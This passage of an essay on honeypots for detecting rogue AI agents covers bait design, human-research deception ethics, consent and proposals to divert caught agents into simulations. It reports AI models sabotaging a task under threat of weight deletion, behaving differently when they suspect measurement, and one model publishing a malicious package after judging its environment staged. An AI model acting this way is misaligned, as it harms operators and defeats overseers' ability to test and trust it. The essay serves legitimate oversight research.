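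In one sense every decoy creates the act, because an agent can't steal a fake password that doesn't exist, but it doesn't create the propensity in the same way. A result obtained with extreme bait is true of extreme circumstances, and quoting it without describing those circumstances is misleading. In the budget task from DeepMind's Gram test, about 60 of every 62 acts of sabotage depended on the threat to wipe the model's weights. Those acts are good evidence of how the model responds to threats, but very poor evidence of what it does on an ordinary budget.

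Persistence has a similar effect. If an agent has a 5% chance of accepting each time a decoy repeats its offer, and the chances are independent, the probability that it accepts at least once in 20 offers is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If a honeypot's keeper offers the bait repeatedly, the share of agents that take it depends as much on the number of offers as on the agents. Counting only the response to the first offer avoids this. Better still, the keeper can show a random half of the agents a passive bait and the other half the same bait with some encouragement. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the encouragement.

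### Rules for deceiving people in research

Psychologists have deceived their subjects for decades under rules meant to limit the harm, and some of these rules would carry over to honeypots. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on people, allows researchers to withhold information only if the study needs it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is a plan to debrief the subjects where appropriate. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires researchers to let subjects withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

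| Rule for human subjects | For the operator | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive only if honest methods won't work | Applies | Applies |
| Keep hidden risks small | Protect secrets and unfinished work | Matters if the agent has interests |
| Explain the deception afterwards | Possible once the operator is known | Possible only while the session lasts |
| Allow subjects to withdraw their data | Possible | Hard to know what a request would mean |

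The first rule is the easiest to test and perhaps the one researchers most often skip. Swarmchasers really could look up map data, so their hidden text could have offered the same service and truthfully named the people running it. Agents might have stayed away, or they might have written anyway, given how readily they accepted help. Publishing both versions at random would have shown whether the deception was necessary.

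Debriefing an agent is easy but may achieve little. A researcher can tell it about the deception before the session ends, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions will have forgotten by the next one. Debriefing is more useful if the agent tells its operator, which it may do, because the operator can change the agent's instructions or ask the researcher to delete any information the agent gave away.

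Eicher and colleagues' report lists considerations for people who interact with rogue agents in future, and they also asked AI models for feedback. A model's feedback can improve a plan, as a colleague's might, but it can't replace consent, because the model consulted is not the agent that will encounter the honeypot. The nearest equivalent in medicine is asking a relative to decide for an unconscious patient, and to play that role, a model would at least have to be the same kind as the agent's. Here, nobody outside Tencent knew which models the agents were running. A model's answer may also depend on how the researcher asks the question, as Anthropic found when it questioned Mythos 5.

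Consent in advance is more promising. Some psychologists tell volunteers that a study may involve deception without saying what it will be, and companies warn their staff to expect fake phishing emails. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional security testers exploring a network interacted extensively with its decoys, even when the researchers had warned them that it contained some. A general warning therefore doesn't have to ruin a honeypot for people, but it might for agents, since some models behave much better when they know that someone is measuring them.

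Researchers could warn the operators instead of the agents. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty recruited researchers used impersonation and social engineering on AI agents that, unlike those in a field honeypot, did not belong to unsuspecting strangers. Other operators could agree to have their agents baited at unannounced times, without warning the agents, and receive the results privately. They could also supply the agents' instructions and the number of sessions, which field honeypots lack. Criminals would not join, so the scheme would measure only the agents of cooperative operators, and ordinary honeypots would still be needed for the rest.

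### Diverting caught agents into a simulation

The LessWrong post that proposed rogue-agent honeypots also suggested that people commit to not destroying a runaway agent as soon as a honeypot detects it. Instead, they would secretly cut it off from the real world, let it continue in a carefully built simulation, and end it only if it did something misaligned there. An agent that expected this treatment might have less reason to fight detection, and one that had done nothing seriously wrong would survive.

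A honeypot keeper couldn't do this alone, because the keeper controls only the decoy. The agent's model and harness run on other machines, and only whoever owns or hosts them could redirect all of the agent's traffic. If the agent turned out to have an operator, the simulation would feed false results into that person's work. And if the agent has interests that matter morally, keeping it in a false world for months is a much more serious deception than leaving a fake password for it to find, though perhaps still better for it than deletion.

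The simulation would also be another test, with the same doubts about whether the agent suspects it is being tested. Some people who discussed the proposal saw this as an advantage, and one argued that even a superintelligent AI might show humanity some mercy if it couldn't rule out that it was in a honeypot. But evidence from current models suggests that suspicion can also make an agent behave worse. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet, it had already decided that its surroundings were staged. If people announced that they put captured agents in convincing simulations, a model in the same position would have one more reason to believe that.
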